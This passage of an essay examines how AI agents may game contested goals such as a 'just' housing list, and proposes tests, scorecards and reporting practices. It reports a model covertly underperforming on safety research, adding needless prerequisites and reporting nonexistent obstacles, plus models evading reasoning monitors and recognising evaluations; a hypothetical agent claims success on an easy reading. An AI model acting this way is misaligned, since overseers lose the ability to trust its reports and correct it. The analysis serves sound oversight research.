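Disagreement shrank when the plan also covered those choices. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the human teams that had studied the soccer referees, and let them depart from it where they thought that was warranted. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's. This was a single example, chosen as an illustration, but it suggests that "justice means allocation by need" would still let a housing agent decide whose need counts, what evidence of need to accept, and how large a difference in waiting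 time to tolerate. The agent could make each of those decisions in the way that saves the most work.

A test can also be too detailed. Gallie thought that what counts as the achievement can change with circumstances that nobody foresees, and a test written in January may be a bad one by March if several hundred refugees arrive in February. The office could let the agent amend its test, as long as it records each change, the date and the reason. One amendment that makes the job easier proves little, but if an agent amended its tests in 40 jobs and nearly every change made the work easier, its reasons would be hard to believe.

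When the office itself specifies which conception of a contested goal it wants, the agent either meets that conception or does not. But a divided council may be unable to agree on one.

### Scoring the result on many conceptions

A divided council can still check how a rulebook performs under each member's conception of the goal. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) propose something like this for algorithms in *One Model Many Scores*. They use multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers list the reasonable options for every decision in a study, run all the combinations, and look at the whole spread of results. In their example, a model that predicts who has public health coverage could get very different fairness scores depending on how they evaluated it. Someone could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a convenient evaluation, which is much harder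 if readers can see all of them.

In the simple case of the lending agent described earlier, the single cut-off satisfies race blindness but not equal opportunity. It must also fail equalized odds and demographic parity, because it earns 99.3% of the maximum profit and no rule that meets either standard can earn more than 80.2%. A lender that saw all four results could not simply accept the claim that "lending is now fair".

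For the housing office, a scorecard could compare the rulebook before and after the agent's edits. The figures are invented.

| Conception of a just allocation | Measure | Old rulebook | New rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rules for everyone | Rules that name a social group | 4 | 0 |
| Equal waits for equal need | Extra months that wheelchair users wait for a suitable flat | 2 | 9 |
| A limit on hardship | Households in severe need that wait more than a year | 40 | 55 |
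| No indirect exclusion | Share of flats that go to refugees, who are 10% of applicants | 9% | 3% |

The agent succeeded completely on the first line of the table and made things worse on the other three. Readers can't tell from the table why the agent chose formal equality, since an agent that sincerely believed in it would have produced the same figures. But the table removes most of what a gaming agent gains by keeping quiet about the rival readings, because the office learns about them anyway.

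Someone other than the agent should choose the lines of the table, because the agent could include five variants of formal equality and leave out need. Some lines also require information that the office may not have. If nobody has recorded which households are in severe need, the third line will be blank, and an office that looks only at the completed lines will favor the conceptions that are easiest to measure. No rulebook can do well on every line, since the extra points for disabled applicants improve the score on the second line and worsen the score on the first. A bad score on one line is therefore a reason to ask about it, but it doesn't establish that the agent did its job badly.

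It is tempting to reduce such a table to one number. Miao and colleagues do this for data analysis with what they call the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could defensibly have run on the same data. Let *T* be the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that pass review, and *t* the reported result. Then

m-value = 2 × the smaller of P(*T* ≤ *t*) and P(*T* ≥ *t*).

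If 2% of acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, for example, the m-value is 0.04. To estimate the m-value, Miao and colleagues had agents with different beliefs generate thousands of analyses and kept those that passed review. This cost about $100 for the question about immigration and welfare.

They then computed m-values for the analyses that human teams had reported on that question. If those analyses had been typical of the defensible ones, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. This is consistent with researchers selecting striking results, but it does not show that any particular team did, because a team with an unusual but better method would also get a low m-value.

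The number also depends on which analyses are compared and how often each appears. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the agents, beliefs and prompts used to generate the analyses, although a second set of agents using a different model agreed on 93% of the human results with m-values below 0.05. Conceptions of justice are harder to handle because there is no neutral way to decide how often each should appear. The housing agent's choice would look typical in a list with ten versions of formal equality and one of need, but extreme if those counts were swapped. A table that shows each conception separately avoids the need to decide how often each should appear.

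### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use automated monitors to read it. If the housing agent wrote that it would use formal equality because that reading needs only four deletions, this would be about the best evidence the office could get. A mention of effort is not enough by itself, because a conscientious agent would also notice that the letters would take days to read, and might then read them or tell the office that it had not.

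Reasoning that never mentions cost is weaker evidence that an agent acted in good faith. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz summarizes Google's safety report on the model of that name as finding that its reasoning is readable by default, but that it can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, although it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

Google says it avoids training models directly against its monitors, or using the monitors' output as a training signal, because it wants the models' reasoning to remain useful for finding misalignment.

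A developer might try to stop agents from picking convenient conceptions by training against a monitor. But penalizing every passage that says one reading of "just" is less work than another might teach the agent to leave out such passages while still choosing the same way. The monitor's results would then improve even though the behavior hadn't changed. The reversal test would still detect the behavior, because it depends on what the agent does and not on what it writes. These are predictions, and nobody appears to have tested them on a contested goal.

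Examining a large amount of a model's reasoning can also be useful when no single passage shows clear evidence of a problem, as OpenAI found when it investigated a model that was doing less work than it could.

### The same task under another description

In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI published its findings that November in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model's reasoning in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misaligned.

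OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The two tasks in each pair used technically identical code and differed only in variable and function names, comments and documentation, which made one look like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden list of criteria on tasks that looked like safety research and about 16% on those that looked like capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

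Nobody could have detected this from one session. The tasks were hard enough that the model left most items undone under either description, so an unfinished safety task looked like an ordinary failure. The code was the same under both descriptions, so comparing them shows that the description made a difference.

To find out why, the researchers first set aside the runs in which the model openly refused, which left a gap of 5 percentage points. The gap was still 4.7 points after they also removed runs in which the reasoning expressed an intention to hold back covertly. It fell to 0.75 points only when they removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. So the reasoning did contain relevant information, but mostly as passing doubts that would mean little in a single transcript. Telling the model to be careful increased the original gap by half.

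The exclusions are weaker evidence than the matched tasks. The researchers controlled how each task looked, but the model's doubts arose during the runs, so something else about those runs could have caused both the doubts and the poorer work. OpenAI found no sign that the model was holding back strategically and considered too much caution the simplest explanation, though it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

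If that explanation is right, the model did less than it could, without saying so, for a reason other than saving effort. When an office finds that its agent has silently done less than the instruction asked, the agent may therefore have been uneasy about the task rather than avoiding work.

Matched tasks could help separate those explanations in the housing case. A matched pair keeps the work the same and changes the description, whereas the reversal test does the opposite. Researchers could turn the housing list into a queue for time on a laboratory microscope. Projects that cannot use any other microscope would get extra points, as disabled applicants do on the housing list. Visiting teams would have a quota, the departments that founded the laboratory would get preference, and joint projects would rank lower under an old clause.

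The agent would then get the same files and an instruction to make the allocation just. If it deleted the group rules for housing but kept the extra points for the microscope, the amount of work could not explain the difference, but reluctance to take political sides might. If it deleted the rules in both cases, but no longer did so when deleting them took a lot of work, avoiding work would be the better explanation.

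This design has a weakness that OpenAI's did not, because changing the subject can change what justice requires, whereas renaming variables doesn't stop code from working. A person can consistently hold that homes should go to those who need them most and that microscope time should go to the best projects, so different readings for the two queues would not prove that the agent is politically cautious. Researchers could reduce this problem by using several pairs and by asking people with various views of justice whether they would treat the two cases in each pair alike.

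Tests of this kind also assume that an agent behaves in them as it does elsewhere. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and Mowshowitz considers even the earlier model highly aware of them. An agent that recognized the reversal test could apply one conception consistently until the test was over. A difference in behavior between the two versions of the test would still be evidence of sensitivity to cost, but finding no difference would be less reassuring. Agents would be less likely to recognize a test built from copies of real past jobs, with their untidy files and irrelevant emails.

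### From many runs to one report

The housing office wants to know whether the agent that revised its own rulebook was gaming. In a hypothetical earlier reversal test of the same model, shown in the last row of the invented table, the agent picked formal equality in 80% of runs when it was easy and in 50% when it was laborious. With enough runs, this result would clearly show that the amount of work influences which reading the model chooses.

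It would not settle what happened in the office's own run. Write *a* for the share that picks formal equality when it is easy and *b* for the share that picks it when it is laborious. At least *a* − *b* of the runs must be ones in which the agent would pick it if it were easy but not if it were laborious. As a share of all the runs that pick it when it is easy, that is at least

(*a* − *b*)/*a* = 30/80 = 37.5%.

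The share would be higher if some runs switched in the opposite direction, but it could not exceed (1 − *b*)/*a*, or 62.5%. So the office cannot tell whether its agent probably chose formal equality because it was easy. For the agent that avoids work, with 92% and 8%, the lower limit is about 91%, so the office could be fairly confident that it chose formal equality for that reason. The office can be that confident about a single run only if the model nearly always chooses whichever reading is easier.

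Unlike someone investigating a human official, an office can restore its old files and run the same agent on the same job a hundred times, with the original costs and with the costs reversed. This would give it figures for its own rulebook instead of someone else's. But runs differ by chance, and the office can't repeat the exact run that produced the report. Unless the log of that run shows that cost decided the matter, the office can only estimate how likely it is that it did.

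Whether a probability is enough depends on who is using it. A developer who sees thousands of jobs can act on a 30-point difference by changing how it trains the model, without knowing which reports were affected. A council that wants to blame the agent for one decision, or refuse to pay for it, needs more than a probability. But the council can correct the waiting list without determining why the agent acted as it did. Greenblatt found that models often admit unfinished work when asked, so the council can start by asking the agent which households now wait longer and checking the answer against the list.

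## When the narrow reading is the right one

Suppose a city runs sheltered flats for people recovering from addiction and tells an AI agent to help the residents "live freely". The agent controls the house rules, the internet connection and the residents' weekly allowances. On a narrow reading of the goal, it would abolish the curfew and the limit on visitors. On a broader reading, a resident who gambles away his allowance is not free, because he can't control his gambling. The agent could then block betting sites, hold back half his money, and report that he is freer than before. Many people would prefer the narrow reading, even if they think gambling is ruining him.

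In his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", Berlin describes how rulers come to make reports like that one. They start from the harmless idea that free people are their own masters. They then divide each person into a rational self, which ought to be in charge, and desires that get in its way. They claim to know what the rational self wants, or identify that self with something larger, such as a nation, class or church. They can then overrule everything the person actually says and call it liberation. Berlin accepts that a government may sometimes be right to coerce people for the sake of justice or public health. He objects to the further claim that this isn't coercion because their real selves agree, which he calls a "monstrous impersonation".

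Democracies can be tempted by this reasoning too. In 2010 France banned face coverings in public places, and some supporters of the law argued it would free women from subjection. A French Muslim woman challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights, saying that she wore a full veil and that nobody pressured her to. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the court held that a state cannot invoke gender equality to ban a practice that women like her defend. It still upheld the ban, on the ground that people need to see one another's faces to live together.

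Rawls gives a reason for restraint that applies even to well-meaning rulers. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argues that free people who reason carefully will keep disagreeing about religion, morality and much of politics, because the evidence is complex, they weigh the same considerations differently, and their judgments depend partly on the lives they have led. He concludes that, at least on basic questions, citizens who use political power over one another owe each other reasons that all of them could reasonably accept. A housing list is a modest use of that power, but a family that drops down the list can still ask for a reason that does not depend on a theory it rejects.

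Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies a similar idea to AI. He argues that theorists' main task is to find fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles and build them into machines. Without such fair principles, he says, some people will impose their views on others. He considers three ways to find them. Developers could look for values that most moral traditions already share, such as human rights, ask which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, or combine people's actual views through voting or deliberation.

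Another, more ordinary reason for restraint is that an agent acts for somebody else. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI compares an agent to a consultant with a written scope of work, who may take only the steps and incur only the costs that the client has explicitly or implicitly accepted. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. A housing office that asks an agent for a just waiting list has not asked it to campaign for higher taxes, even if justice requires that.

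### The argument for restraint

Together these points make an argument for narrow readings:

1. Informed people disagree about what justice and liberation require, and the instruction does not choose between their conceptions.
2. Nobody should have to live under a disputed conception unless someone with the authority to do so has chosen it fairly.
3. An agent has only the authority its principal gave it, and a contested word does not by itself hand over that choice.
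4. A narrow conception imposes less than a broad one on the people who reject it.
5. If the agent does too little, the principal can add more later, but the principal may be unable to undo too much.
6. Until the principal chooses, the agent should therefore act on the narrowest admissible conception.

The argument works well for the sheltered flats. The allowances belong to the residents, and the city never asked the agent to manage their spending. If the agent only abolishes the curfew, the city can still offer help with gambling next month.

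The case for restraint works badly for the waiting list, because the narrow conception there does not impose less. So far, "narrow" has meant the conception that takes the agent the least work. Deleting the extra points for disabled applicants takes almost no work, but it leaves wheelchair users waiting longer for a flat they can get into. The argument needs to rank conceptions by how much each imposes on people who reject it. On that ranking, restraint would have meant leaving the points alone until the office had decided about them, so the argument counts against what the housing agent did.

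Doing too little can also be hard to correct. A ground-floor flat given to someone else may not become available again for years. Most of the freed families who lost their plots on the Sherman land never got them back.

The claim about authority has exceptions. Some principals, like Dworkin's imaginary parent, want the agent to use its own judgment. A council could leave the choice to the agent in the same way, though it would still answer to voters for the result.

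Rawls and Gabriel also support only a weaker conclusion. Rawls thought that any reasonable political conception must give all citizens enough means to use their freedoms, so his standard would rule out some very narrow conceptions of justice. Gabriel distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which aims at the best scheme for a whole society. He sees sense in the minimalist view but thinks people may eventually need to go beyond it, since a safe system can still be far from what they want. His argument also concerns values for AI in general, whereas a city council can already settle its own disputes by voting. If choosing fairly matters most, the agent should send the question back to the council, whichever conception is narrowest.

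### Why a narrow reading is not neutral

A narrow reading usually leaves existing property and power where they are. In 1905 the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day. In *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), Sunstein argues that the Court went wrong by treating the existing distribution of wealth and bargaining power as natural, so that only changing it seemed partisan. But that distribution depended on laws of property and contract that governments had written and enforced.

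The housing rulebook gives a point for each year of residence, and that was also someone's decision. An agent that keeps this rule but deletes the refugee quota has taken a side, even though it added nothing to the rulebook.

Berlin saw that non-interference could do harm as well. In his introduction to a 1969 collection that included the lecture, he wrote that "freedom for the wolves has often meant death to the sheep". He also admitted in the lecture that the negative idea of liberty could be abused in the same way as the positive one, by protecting a "real" self from interference instead of the actual person. So his warning is mainly about overruling people in their own name, and an agent can do that with a narrow conception too. For example, it could tell a wheelchair user that she gains from losing her points because equal rules respect her dignity.

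An agent that is right to act on the narrow reading should still not claim to have achieved more than it did. Garrison could call his society's work finished while admitting that freed people still lacked equal rights. American law treats human agents similarly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of that law, limits an agent's authority to what the agent reasonably understands the principal's words and objectives to allow. It also requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to know. The agent in the sheltered flats can report that it abolished the curfew and the limit on visitors, but it should not report that the residents now live freely, because many people think the man who gambles does not.

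### Always taking the narrowest reading

A developer could tell an agent to use the narrowest admissible reading whenever the principal has not chosen one. This is quick and avoids the most ambitious mistakes. However, if "narrowest" means the least work, the agent's interpretation of justice will vary with how each office keeps its files.

A fixed default would be more predictable. If every agent read "just" as formal equality unless told otherwise, the choice would not depend on which reading was easiest to satisfy, so it would not count as interpretive gaming. Offices that knew about the default could override it. But if an office did not know, the default would apply to everyone it serves without the office having chosen it, and a developer would have picked one side of a political dispute for thousands of councils.

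Contract law suggests a more cautious default. When a contract for the sale of goods does not state a quantity, American courts generally refuse to supply one. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ayres and Gertner argue that such a rule can be useful because neither side wants the result, so both have a reason to state the quantity themselves. The housing agent's equivalent would be to change nothing and explain why. That would protect the wheelchair user's place but leave refugees at the bottom of the list until the office decided.

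### Satisfying every conception at once

An agent could try to avoid the choice by meeting all the admissible conceptions at once. This works when the conceptions require different but compatible things, such as abolishing slavery and securing the vote, but not when one rules out what another requires.

Take two housing applicants who differ only in that one is disabled. Let *x* be the disabled applicant's points and *y* the other applicant's. Then

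formal equality requires *x* = *y*, and preferential treatment requires *x* > *y*.

No rulebook can satisfy both. A compromise such as halving the extra points does not help. It still leaves *x* greater than *y*, which violates formal equality, and it may give the disabled applicant fewer points than a believer in preferential treatment thinks justice requires. Rewording the rule to mention stairs instead of disability would not help much either. The agent's text search would find nothing, but a councillor who objects to treating the two applicants differently would probably still object.

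The word "aligned" presents a similar problem. Suppose a developer tells an agent to make a language model more aligned, and the agent trains it to make fewer false statements. As Jha and colleagues point out, this makes the model more reliable and may reduce the spread of misinformation. But researchers who worry that AI could escape human control may object because it also makes the model more capable. Jha and colleagues conclude that some ideals of alignment cannot always be pursued together, and they urge researchers to acknowledge the differences.

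The agent can look for changes that every admissible conception supports. Deleting the clause against unmarried couples is probably one. If the agent makes only those changes, it will get less done the more conceptions the council's members hold. An agent trying to finish the task could also drop conceptions from the list until the remaining ones agreed.

### Asking the principal

A question costs time. Whether it is worth asking depends on how likely the principal is to reject the agent's reading, and on how hard the work would be to undo. The agent should ask if

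chance of rejection × cost of undoing the work > cost of waiting for an answer.

Suppose the office has a 40% chance of rejecting the agent's edits, undoing them would take 20 days of staff time, and waiting for an answer would lose the equivalent of 3 days. Going ahead would lose 8 days on average, so the agent should ask. If the agent only wants to reword a heading, with a 5% chance of rejection and an hour's work to undo it, asking would take more time than it saves. Once the office has let a flat under the new list, the work becomes very hard to undo because someone else lives there.

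The wording of the question also affects the answer. People will tend to say yes to "Should the same rules apply to everyone?" and no to "Should wheelchair users wait longer than other people for a suitable flat?", though both questions here are about the same edit. A fair question would describe the edit and who would gain and lose from it.

Asking a divided council to define "just" could reopen its dispute and delay every reform, even those all its members support. The agent can reduce this risk by asking about specific rules instead. Councillors who could never agree on a definition of justice might still agree to keep the points for disabled applicants.

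Some principals want a flattering answer. The head of the housing office, facing an inquiry, might choose whichever conception of justice the current list satisfies and ask for a report saying that the allocation is just. The head may be entitled to make that choice, but it does not change how long refugees wait, and the agent should still name the conception in any report that goes to the council. Otherwise the head will have used the agent to do what the housing agent did on its own.

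### Acting on a stated conception

The remaining policy is for the agent to choose one conception of the goal, say which one it chose, and report what rival conceptions would still require. OpenAI gives its models similar advice for an everyday case, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). A model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

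The policy lets work continue and gives the principal what it needs to object. It also rules out interpretive gaming by definition. The agent may still have picked the conception because it was quick, so the report should mention that too.

Disclosure can cause problems too. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. Those advisers inflated their advice even more when their interest was disclosed, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. An agent trained to disclose its readings might likewise choose convenient ones more often, and a busy official might skim past the disclosure. The agent also decides which rival conceptions to mention, so it could list only weak ones.

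Most importantly, disclosure does not help a wheelchair user whose flat has already gone to someone else. When the principal can easily reverse the work, the best of these policies is usually to act on one conception and say which one. For the waiting list, the agent should make the changes that all the serious conceptions support, draft the disputed changes, and ask before any disputed change affects who gets a flat.

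### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The current version dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models must understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

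The new text of the Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, rejects both extreme literalism and its opposite. Following instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, while a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgment with its own. A model may point out consequences and help people reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This warning is very close to Berlin's complaint about rulers who speak for people's real selves. When an instruction is ambiguous, the model should cover all the likely readings if it can, and it should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

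Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means. The airline turns out to make exceptions only for bereaved travelers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. By the same standard, a housing agent that cannot meet the conception of its goal it thinks correct should say so, not switch to an easier one and claim success.

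OpenAI wants its models to be objective on political questions by default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. For example, someone who once mentioned being a committed Democrat and now asks about a Supreme Court decision on federal agencies should get both supporters' and critics' arguments.

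This rule is easier to follow in an answer than in an action. A model answering a question can describe both sides of the dispute over disability points, but a model writing the rulebook has to either include the points or leave them out. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Choosing a conception of justice for a waiting list would be a difficult case.

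Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), relies more on character and judgment than on rules. It asks Claude models to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. A model that declines part of a task should not deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. During long jobs, it should also beware of motivated reasoning toward conclusions that would let it finish some version of the task. That warning describes interpretive gaming fairly well, although it also covers ordinary shortcuts. When waiting for a human would take a long time, the model should look for ways to pose its question, make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime.

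Under the constitution, models should give balanced information on politics, use neutral terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Anthropic had already described this aim as "political even-handedness" in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wanted Claude to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Like OpenAI's rule, this guidance suits a model that discusses politics better than it suits one that has to carry out a policy.

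Both companies also depend on models to interpret these documents, which contain open-ended words too. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI compared an earlier Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people. OpenAI used a model to rank responses according to the Spec, and conceded that even the instruction to fulfill requests from "any point on the opinion spectrum" can be read in more than one way.

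OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published documents, using 2,360 prompts. GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average and did better at presenting varied political opinions than at avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, and the test covered single responses, so it gives little idea of how a current agent would behave over a long political task.

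### A completion report for the housing office

Suppose the housing agent had removed the clause on unmarried couples, which no serious conception supports, and kept its other edits in a draft. With the invented figures used earlier for the old and new rulebooks, its report might read like this:

> The only change to the allocation rules is the removal of the clause that moved unmarried couples down the list. A draft rulebook, which is not in force, would apply the same rules to every applicant by deleting the extra points for disabled applicants, the refugee quota and the preference for veterans. This is one view of what "just" means, and it was the quickest to put into practice, but the council has not said whether it shares that view. Under the draft, wheelchair users would wait 9 months longer than other applicants for a suitable flat, compared with 2 months longer under the old rules.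 Refugees, who are 10% of applicants, would get 3% of flats instead of 9%, and the number of households in severe need that wait more than a year would rise from 40 to 55. These estimates leave out 60 households whose needs the office has not recorded. Other views of "just" would require different changes. If equal need should mean an equal wait, the office should keep the disability points and probably increase them. If no household in severe need should wait more than a year, the office would have to house 40 households sooner, and the city may not have enough flats for that under any rules. If rules should not exclude people indirectly, the office should reduce or remove the point for each year of residence, which the draft keeps. The office needs to decide whether to keep the disability points, the refugee quota and the veterans' preference, and whether to change the residence points.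 A ground-floor flat becomes free on Monday, and unless the office decides otherwise before then, the agent will offer it under the current rules, which include the disability points.
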